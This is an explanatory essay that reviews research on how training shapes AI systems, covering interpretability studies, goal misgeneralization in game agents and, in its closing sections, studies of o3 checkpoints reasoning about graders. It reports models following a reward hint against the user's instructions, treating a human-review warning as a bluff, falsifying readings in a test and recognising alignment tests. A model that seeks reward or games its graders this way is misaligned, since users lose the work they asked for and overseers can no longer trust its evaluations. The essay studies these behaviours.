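One task was to decode a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so that "Stay here" becomes "Fgnl urer". The decoding rule is the same whether or not the message makes sense, but GPT-4 decoded messages correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13 per cent of the time when it was an unlikely one.

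A predictor might make this mistake if it decodes the letters imperfectly. Suppose its decoding favours the correct but odd message over a more ordinary one by four to one, but it also treats the ordinary message as ten times as likely to appear in text. Combining the two, it will favour the ordinary message by ten to four. If it decoded every letter with certainty, the second ratio would not affect its answer. The errors therefore come from a limited network relying on how common messages are in text, and an ideal predictor of correctly solved ciphers would not make them.

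GPT-4 had already gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, so those stages had not removed the effect. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. o1 did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But its decoding accuracy still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely, and it used fewer reasoning tokens when the answer was likely.

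These results are the best evidence for the critics' view that a chatbot still carries the effects of prediction training. They show that we can use the training objective to decide where to look for errors. They don't show that the models work by shallow word association, since a model that decodes half of its messages is doing more than recalling common phrases, and people also find a sentence easier to read when its words are the ones they expect. Since o1 is two years old, a newer model might decode both kinds of message almost perfectly. Researchers would then need a harder task to find out whether the influence of prediction training had disappeared or was just too small for this task to detect.

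## Inspection of trained networks: what mechanisms prediction training produced

The cipher tests suggest that prediction training still affects a model's answers, but they can't show the computation that produces an answer. To find it, researchers have to examine the numbers inside the network as it runs and change some of them to see how its answers change. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, and its most complete results come from tiny networks that do a single task.

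### Several ways to add on a clock

Modular addition wraps around to zero at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. Each network read two numbers and had to give the right answer a high probability, which is like next-token prediction with a vocabulary of 59 tokens.

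There are only 3,481 possible sums, so a network could memorize them all. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues found that some small networks did first learn their training sums by heart, while getting other sums wrong, and only much later in training learned to solve the others too. Neel Nanda and colleagues then worked out what a network of this kind had learned to do. Its algorithm is now known as the Clock, and on a 12-hour circle it works like this:

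1. Place each number on the circle. The number 8 goes at 240° and 6 at 180°. The network stores each position as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle.
2. Add the angles. The network can do this by multiplying coordinates, because cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*, and a similar rule gives the sine. Here the result is 420°, which is the same as 60°.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the result. The answer 2, at 60°, scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

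With 59 numbers, neighbours on the circle are only about 6° apart, so the closest wrong answer scores 0.994, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The networks widen this gap by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. In one network, going from 0 to 1 meant moving 17 places round the first circle, 3 round the second and 44 round the third. When the Clock scores from these three circles are added, the right answer gets 3 and no wrong answer gets more than 1.94.

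Zhong and colleagues found that some networks used a different procedure, which they named the Pizza. It also places the numbers on a circle, but then averages the two points. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction 210°, and the midpoint between 12 and 2 lies directly opposite, at 30°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on this same line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line is nearest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

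This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line:

| Sum on a 12-hour circle | Score of the right answer, Clock | Score of the right answer, Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 = 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1 | 0 |

The two algorithms therefore predict different patterns of confidence in a network's answers. Zhong and colleagues tested these predictions on two networks by deleting all but one circle from each. One network's accuracy then fell to zero for pairs of numbers that were certain distances apart, as the Pizza predicts, while the other's did not depend on the distance between the numbers. The Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the first network's outputs, and the Clock formula for only 75 per cent. This network got 33 per cent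 of the sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three, so the circles together handled pairs that one circle alone got wrong.

The networks differed in their attention, the part of a transformer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Attention can multiply numbers, as the Clock requires. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which the other layers can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues kept the data and the task the same while gradually reducing the role of attention. The networks switched from the Clock to the Pizza, and wider networks switched after a smaller reduction.

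Many networks did neither. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged their numbers in clean circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of deeper networks did. Others arranged them in lines or twisted curves, and Zhong and colleagues didn't work out how those networks added. Their test for circles was strict, which may partly explain why they found so few when *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure a "robust empirical regularity" across studies of this task.

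### Are the Clock and the Pizza really different?

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the distinction. They trained hundreds of networks and also examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind. They grouped all the neurons that used the same circle, rather than studying single neurons, and looked at the shape their activity formed. In both kinds of network, this shape was a filled disc, as expected from averaging two points on a circle. They conclude that the two kinds of network use the same algorithm, and that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They found a torus (the surface of a doughnut) instead in networks that received the two numbers side by side rather than added together.

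McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose that all these networks use one abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each of a network's circles narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on that circle, and only the right answer is in every group. If so, the number of circles a network needs should grow only logarithmically with the size of the problem, and McCracken and colleagues found that it did.

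Whether these networks share a mechanism depends partly on how detailed our description is. Two programs can sort a list by the same general method and still differ in almost every line of code. But nobody could have derived any of these descriptions from the training objective alone.

Large language models can also have general procedures for addition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. The model reuses a single mechanism for ordinary base-10 addition in calculations with months, weekdays and hours, rather than having a separate circle of 12 for months, 7 for weekdays and 24 for hours.

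### Tracing a computation in a large model

Researchers can't yet take apart a whole commercial language model the way they can a network that only does addition. One difficulty is that a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, their employer. They trained a second network to reproduce the activity of the model's neurons using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and researchers can often tell what a given feature responds to, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, which shows how features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the answer.

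Researchers asked a language model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They traced the answer using a graph of a substitute network built to approximate the model. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct route to the answer was active at the same time. Because the graph only suggests what happens in the original model, the researchers tested it there. They suppressed the model's Texas features and activated California features instead, and it answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorized that "Dallas" goes with "Austin", this change should not have produced the capital of California.

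### How a model knows when to end a line

Much of the text that models train on has lines of a fixed width, as in old emails and court judgments. In such text the next token is sometimes a line break, but the model receives tokens of varying length, with no record of how many characters each contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

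In one of their examples, the lines are 50 characters wide, the current line has 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum" with its space and full stop, needs ten. The model gets to a line break in four steps:

1. It estimates how many characters the line has so far. Several attention heads (units of attention that each look back at certain earlier tokens) contribute to this estimate. Each one makes a rough guess from the number of tokens since the last line break and corrects it for unusually long or short words. Five heads in the first layer together account for 93 per cent of the variation in the true count.
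2. It estimates the width of the lines from the distance between earlier line breaks.
3. It compares the two. Other attention heads respond strongly when the count is slightly below the width. One of these heads gives about the same output when there are 5 characters left as when there are 17, but several heads that respond most strongly at different distances can together tell the cases apart.
4. It compares the space left with the length of the word it is about to write. If the word doesn't fit, features that favour a line break become active.

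When Haiku stores the count, its average activity for each value lies along a rippling curve that mostly fits into six dimensions. A single number that grew with the count would squeeze 150 values onto one line, where neighbouring values would be hard to tell apart, and a separate direction for each value would take up 150 dimensions. The attention heads in step 3 compare the count with the width by rotating one curve until it lines up with the other, which they couldn't do if the counts lay on a straight line.

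The researchers ran two experiments to test whether the count affects the model's predictions. They first deleted the roughly six dimensions that hold the count, and the predictions became much worse only when the next token was a line break. They then replaced the activity for a count of 42 with the average activity for other counts, without changing the text, and the model switched between continuing the line and breaking it.

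The researchers also used what they had learned about the mechanism to trick the model. Some of the counting heads look back from one line break to the previous one. In records of changes to computer code, the symbols "@@" mark another place from which a count might start, and the same heads look at those symbols too. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum sentence, the heads looked at it and the model no longer predicted a line break. Of the 180 character pairs they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols used in code. This is another error that comes from the training data.

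This is a literal next-token task, so Astral Codex Ten uses it as evidence that predicting tokens need not mean looking up which tokens tend to follow which. The study shows that a model can make its prediction by measuring and comparing quantities that appear nowhere in its input. Tracking line width is a simple skill, though, and we can't infer from it that the model reasons well about anything else.

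We can be fairly confident that prediction training taught this skill. The researchers point out that even tiny models can do it, and an earlier study found it in the smallest Pythia model, a base model with 70 million weights. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compares how well several openly available models place line breaks and reports that size isn't the only factor.

The explanation remains incomplete. A simple rule based on step 4 separates places where the line should break from places where it shouldn't with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of the errors come from the model's wrong guesses about the next word. Gurnee and colleagues did not study how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words made of several tokens. They also ruled out the possibility that, in the last step, the model predicts words as usual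 and then transfers the probability of every word that is too long to the line break. When they removed the line breaks from the text and compared the model's predictions, the probabilities differed too much to fit this explanation.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

To predict whether a line will break, the model has to compute which word would come after the break, so it already computes more than the next token. Lindsey and colleagues found a clearer case when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ended the second with "a starving rabbit".

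The researchers expected the model to write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme when it reached the end. In the attribution graph, however, important steps took place at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for rhyming words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The features for these rhyming words later helped produce the last word.

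The researchers tested this by suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activating a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, at one token at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break, so the model was choosing a candidate there and using it several words later.

Changing the target word also changed the words leading up to it. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When the researchers activated "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green", although this no longer rhymed. This behaviour meets the standard for a proximate goal, because the model changed the rest of the line to suit the new target. But the goal lasted for one line of verse, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model has goals that last longer.

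Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, their tool may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned ahead.

A model trained to predict one token at a time can learn to prepare for a word several tokens away. The training loss is summed over all the tokens, and a transformer can use numbers it computed at earlier tokens when it predicts a later one. If numbers computed at the line break would help it predict "rabbit" seven words later, gradient descent adjusts the weights to produce them, whether or not they help predict the very next word.

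In 2024 Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine trained language models so that the loss at each token could not affect what the network computed at earlier tokens. On an artificial task that required preparing for later tokens, these models did clearly worse than normally trained ones. On ordinary text the difference was small, which suggests that the information small models need to predict the next word is mostly the same information they need later. The gap on ordinary text grew with model size.

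Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, where people may have preferred its poems when they rhymed. The study therefore shows that a model that outputs one token at a time can plan ahead, but not which stage of training produced this ability.

### Board states from a list of moves

Each of these mechanisms handles one small task. A network that predicts well may also learn a model of the world that its data came from. The best-known evidence for this comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and capture their opponent's discs by trapping them. A move is legal only if it captures a disc, so a player must know the whole position to tell which moves are legal.

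In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move in Othello, using lists of moves from about 20 million random but legal games. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move about once in 10,000 times. To check whether it had memorized games, the researchers trained another network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. That network still almost always chose legal moves in games that began with the excluded move.

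They then looked for the board inside the network by training a probe, a small separate network, to work out the contents of each square from the main network's activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent when the main network had random weights.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing wooden letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information. To test whether their network used its information about the board, Li and colleagues changed its activity so that, according to the probe, a disc had switched colour. The network's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that position, so its internal board was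 guiding its predictions.

At first, simple probes looking for black and white discs failed, and only complicated probes worked. Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found the reason in 2023. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, the way people describe the board. This is enough to determine the legal moves, and a simple probe could detect it.

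### Accurate predictors without an accurate map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found the opposite in 2024 with taxi journeys in New York. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions, and the networks gave legal next turns almost every time. A network that had learned the street map should allow the same turns after any two routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination, but these networks often allowed different ones. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by a network's predictions, it included streets that don't exist, some of which passed over other streets.

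The errors hardly affected ordinary journeys, but they mattered when the researchers forced the networks to take detours. Vafa said that closing 1 per cent of the streets reduced the accuracy of the directions from nearly 100 to 67 per cent. On routes common in the training data, a faulty map gave almost as low a loss as a correct one.

Vafa and colleagues also tested two Othello networks, both trained to predict the next move. The one trained on random games passed, but the one trained on championship games did not. Experts avoid many legal moves, so their games contain less evidence of what the rules allow. In this case, what a network learned about the game depended more on its data than on its objective.

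In a 2025 study, also led by Vafa, researchers trained a network on simulated planetary orbits from many solar systems, and it predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. To test whether it had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity, which explains all the orbits, they gave it a small amount of further training to output the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. The formula made no physical sense, and it changed when they used a different set of solar systems. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler also predicted planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, without knowing why they moved that way.

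The test measures how a network uses what it has learned when it begins a new task, so the test could miss knowledge that a few further examples don't bring out. The researchers ran the same kind of test on Othello networks. After further training, the networks often gave a wrong board that allowed the same next moves as the right one. Prediction training rewards a network for predicting the next move, and two boards with the same legal moves call for the same prediction, though their legal moves may differ as the game continues.

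These studies agree more than they seem to. Li and colleagues showed that a network had an internal representation of the board that it could use to choose legal moves, and the later work showed that such a network may lack parts of what we would include in a model of the game. Finding out whether a good predictor has a map, or a law of physics, requires testing that particular network in situations its training data rarely covered.

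### How much inspection explains

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The cases they published are successes, which they describe as a biased sample that captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their substitute network doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and the graphs represent the differences as error terms that nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model, so the graphs don't explain why the model attends to some tokens and not others.

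Their conclusions also depend on researchers' judgement about what to call a feature and which features to group together. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* gives the example of pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. Researchers refer to "the" pre-eclampsia feature as shorthand for several representations with slightly different content. Lindsey and colleagues reduced the risk of fooling themselves by choosing their labels and groups before they measured the effect of changing the features.

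A feature's label can mislead if nobody tests it. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but they couldn't tell what the features were for from the passages that activated them until they tested the features on text they had wrapped at known widths. Before looking at features, they had used probes for quantities they picked themselves, which failed because the model didn't store those quantities in the form they expected.

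Mechanisms are also easier to find for some behaviours than for others. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that a model performs consistently well, because the mechanisms tend to be clearer. Good evidence that a model places line breaks by counting characters is therefore not evidence that equally clear mechanisms produce its legal advice. There is also no general theory to fill the gaps. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic that one will emerge, but acknowledge that there is still "no unified scientific framework" to explain how or why neural networks perform so well.

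A complete account of a network's algorithm wouldn't settle whether the network understands what it is doing. A network that adds perfectly modulo 59 can't use a sum to work out when a meeting will end, as a person who understands addition can, because it has never learned anything about meetings. Llama comes closer, since it uses a single mechanism for months, weekdays and hours. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that finding such a mechanism gives us a reason to trust the model on sums it hasn't seen, as long as the model keeps using the mechanism and the mechanism keeps controlling the answer. We can check both conditions without agreeing on what understanding is.

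## Controlled training experiments: game-playing agents that learned something other than their reward

Researchers can run dissociation tests on agents they have trained themselves. They make some feature of a game coincide with the reward in nearly every training level, then separate the two. Outcome devaluation follows the same logic, except that researchers change how much a rat values the outcome, whereas in the game experiments they usually change where the outcome is.

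### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in the style of Sonic. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

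Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game for a different test. They trained a network on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. Its only input was the screen image, and it received a reward of 10 for the coin, which was always against the wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

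Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct throughout training and the CoinRun agent got a lower score than it could have.

An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway, so it is hard to say how often the agent failed to go for the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.1 per cent of them, while a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5 per cent. They think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in view behind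 the agent.

The paper promotes a proprietary method as the solution, so the researchers had a reason to make the ordinary agent look bad. But *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found the same behaviour with a different training algorithm. Their agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible.

### The agent did not follow its own estimate of reward

The algorithm Langosco and colleagues used trains two components together. The actor chooses moves, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. Training uses these estimates to determine which moves to strengthen, so if any part of the agent represented reward, it would be the critic.

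Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to associate the end wall with reward.

They then changed the game so that the agent could walk through the end wall. An agent that followed the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. The real agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. So the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, the actor had learned to move right, and neither had learned to respond to the coin.

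This result supports Turner's view that a policy trained with reward doesn't necessarily aim at reward. The result is less surprising given that the actor never uses the critic when it picks a move. An agent that planned by searching for situations with high estimated reward might have stopped at the wall, but it would still have ignored the coin.

### How much training is needed to correct the goal

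Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. When they did this in 2 per cent of levels, the agents went for the coin far more reliably in the test, and larger shares helped more.

An agent that ignored the coin would have lost very little reward in this training. By Armstrong's count, such an agent misses the coin in about 41 per cent of the levels where the coin is placed at random. If only 2 per cent of levels place it at random, the agent loses at most about 0.8 per cent of the available reward. Apparently such a small loss can be enough to change what an agent learns to pursue.

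However, developers can't rely on this. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out when ordinary training could leave the wrong goal in place. Suppose the total reward in any level is between 0 and 1, and the correlate and the true goal call for different behaviour in a share α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the correlate everywhere then scores, on average, at most α below the best possible. If training only gets within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, it may produce such an agent. For instance, if the two goals call for different behaviour in one level in a thousand, an agent with the wrong goal can score within 0.001 of the best. The theorem doesn't establish how often this will happen.

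One proposed remedy is to train the agent alongside a second program that looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent always runs to one corner of a maze, this program puts the reward somewhere else. An agent that does nearly as well as possible against such an opponent will provably do nearly as well as possible in any other mix of the same levels. In experiments, existing methods of this type were more robust than training on random levels, but they sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal. Developers must also be able to create the situations that would reveal a wrong goal and give the correct reward in them.

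### A maze agent's signal for the cheese

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. This is better evidence of a goal than the CoinRun result, because moving right and jumping over things could be a habit, but reaching the corner takes a different series of turns in each new maze.

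Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside a similar agent. During training, the cheese had been somewhere in a five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. The researchers tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point. It went to the cheese in about 71 per cent of them, so the rewards had produced an agent with two goals.

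Which goal the agent pursued depended partly on distance. A formula based on three distances in the maze predicted its choice 82 per cent of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. Straight-line distance would not affect an agent that considered only the length of the journey, so seeing cheese nearby seems to have triggered the pursuit.

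About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, each roughly a map of the maze. In 11 of these grids, the researchers saw high values at the location of the cheese. To test whether the agent used these 11 grids, they replaced them with the ones the network had computed for a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

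They could also redirect the agent by raising just one of 32,768 numbers, a single value in one of the 11 grids. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. This didn't work for every location, and it worked less well the further the target was from the route to the top right corner. Putting real cheese in the chosen place worked better than changing all 11 grids, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

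The researchers found an internal signal for the cheese's location and changed it, and the agent headed for the new location. This is unusually direct evidence of what an agent's behaviour is aimed at. The agent had never received the reward as an input, so the cheese was the closest thing to reward that it could see.

### An agent that could see its reward

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that did receive its most recent rewards as an input. It had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world in an order it didn't know. It got a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative one for visiting a wrong sphere. During training, the world sometimes contained an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the expert and to remember the order after the expert had gone.

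The researchers then swapped the expert for a bot that always went to the wrong sphere. The agent followed it from sphere to sphere as the negative rewards piled up, and it did far worse than a policy that moved at random. It still found its way around obstacles well. (When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it just got stuck, which is a failure of ability and not goal misgeneralization.)

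Shah and colleagues point out that the agent had enough information to realize that it was visiting the wrong spheres. But the bots it met in training had always been right, so it had probably never needed to check them against its rewards. By contrast, the network with a memory that learned to switch levers when the payouts stopped had been trained on levers that kept changing. A policy that is shown its reward will therefore act on that information only if training has made it useful.

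### Which correlate will an agent learn?

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn correlates of the real goal that are simpler than the goal or turn up more often. In one of their games, an agent collected keys and used them to open chests, but was rewarded only for opening chests. They trained it with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

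But simple rules about which features an agent will pursue don't apply consistently across experiments. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour. The two teams used different networks and different objects, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

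Brown and Young tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history. They trained 298 small agents to find objects such as a red cross in mazes, and gave some of them a second stage of training with a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. For agents trained without distracting objects, scores for the objects, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, predicted the preferred object in about 90 per cent of the rest.

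Their model gives each feature, such as "red" or "cross", a value. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their total is high enough, and features that the network learns faster get more of the increase. Suppose that the total has to reach 10, that shapes are learned four times as fast as colours, and that every value starts at 0. Leaving out some details of the model, we would get these values:

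| Training | Cross | Plus sign | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Red plus sign only | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red plus sign | 8 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

In the last row, red already has a value of 2 when the second stage begins, so red and the plus sign together need to gain only 8 more. The plus sign gains 6.4 and red gains 1.6. The cross keeps its value because no cross appears in the second stage. If we then offered this agent a blue cross and a blue plus sign, it would choose the cross about 83 per cent of the time, although its most recent training rewarded it only for finding a plus sign.

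The real agents showed the same general pattern. Goals from the first stage persisted after the second, and a feature that appeared in both stages gained value at the expense of new ones. Brown and Young's model, fitted only to agents with one stage of training, also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one run for each training history. Developers also train language models in stages, but Brown and Young haven't tested their model on those.

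### Reward itself as a correlate

These experiments showed that a policy can earn a high reward throughout training while pursuing something that was only correlated with that reward. They provide little evidence about how often this happens because, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, researchers designed many of the examples to produce it.

These experiments also can't show whether a system that understands what reward is would pursue it. The CoinRun and maze agents saw only images of a game, and nothing in the images represented a grader or a training process. The agents could learn to want a corner or a wall, but they couldn't realistically learn to want reward, as a language model that already has the concept could.

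For such a model, reward is another thing that correlates with the task. Bengio and colleagues say that reward tampering can be seen as a form of goal misgeneralization. But the remedy that worked in CoinRun may not work here. Developers can move the coin so that an agent that runs to the wall loses reward. They can't create a training level that makes an agent lose reward by successfully pursuing it, and a program that searches for levels where the agent scores badly wouldn't find one either.

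Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about adding variety to training in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They separate reward from the task differently, by changing what a language model believes its grader rewards.

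## Controlled tests: do language models trained by reinforcement learning seek reward?

A company that trains a language model to write code may grade each attempt by running tests on it. One model might learn to write the program the user needs, and another to write whatever passes the tests. As long as the tests check for what the user needs, both models write the same programs and earn the same rewards, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them work.

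Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their definition of a grader covers anything that judges the model's output, including the program that scores a safety test and a monitor that watches a model in use. A model that earns high rewards without any notion of a grader is not reward-seeking. They expect a model to seek reward on some kinds of task and not others, so their results apply only to the tasks they tested.

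### What models write about their graders

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an obvious first step is to read it. In March 2026 OpenAI published a study of the reasoning of o3, a successor to o1. The researchers compared checkpoints, copies of a network saved at different points in training, from a stretch of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve o3's abilities and came before any safety training.

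They looked for metagaming, their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt. Metagaming became more common during this training, both on hard engineering tasks and on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. On the alignment tests, the share of cases in which the model remarked that someone was testing its alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this stretch of training contained no such tests.

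Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In a test called Log Falsification, an agent records readings above a permitted limit and has a motive to falsify them. Metagaming rose steadily on this test while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. In one case the model wrote that "maybe the dataset's scoring uses LLM to evaluate believability". It also began to search its surroundings for a grader, and to use words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might judge it.

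In another test, the researchers told the model that a high score on a quiz would stop its developers from deploying it. As training went on, the model reasoned more and more about being evaluated in this version, but not in a version where a low score would block deployment.

Reward hacking did not grow in the same way, and successful hacks stayed very rare across the training tasks throughout this period. A habit of thinking about graders can spread without successful hacks, because working out what a sound grader checks for also raises a model's score.

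The released version of o3 had been through safety training as well, and its behaviour had changed in different directions on different tests:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misbehaviour, late checkpoint | Misbehaviour, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Quiz where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
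| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

On Log Falsification, the model may have learned to behave well for the reasons its developers intended, or it may have learned to keep acting on its thoughts about the grader without writing them down. OpenAI could not yet tell which.

Written reasoning is hard to interpret even when it mentions reward. Turner points out that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way AIs talk in its training text. It might also want reward, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Written reasoning also doesn't always determine the action that follows it, and a model can act on beliefs about its grader that it never writes down.

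### A stray note about reward

A more direct test is to offer a model a reward for disobeying the user. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes such a test on o3 checkpoints. The model had to output a number, and a hint in the prompt indicated that an odd number would earn reward, even though outputting one would violate the direct instruction. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3.

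To test whether the model was following any conspicuous hint, the researchers changed the name of the field that described the reward. The model did not follow the hint when they called the field a cost or a loss, but when they called it a score or a grade, the model followed the hint more and more often as training went on. The late checkpoint followed the hint even when the researchers wrote it in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, which the model decoded entirely in its reasoning.

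Warnings reduced this behaviour but did not stop it. The researchers told the model that following the hint would be misaligned, that they didn't want it to, and that a human would read its reasoning if it went against the user's instructions. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint, often after concluding that the threat of review was a bluff.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict. A user asked a version of the model from late in training for a random odd number, a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. It gave up the task to satisfy the grader, but the situation was artificial and the researchers picked the example by hand.

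This method works less well when a model takes a prompt to be a test. When Højmark and colleagues stated in the prompt that users and graders wanted different things, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the users' preferred style. In another case, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, so siding with users does not rule out reward seeking.

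### Changing what a model believes

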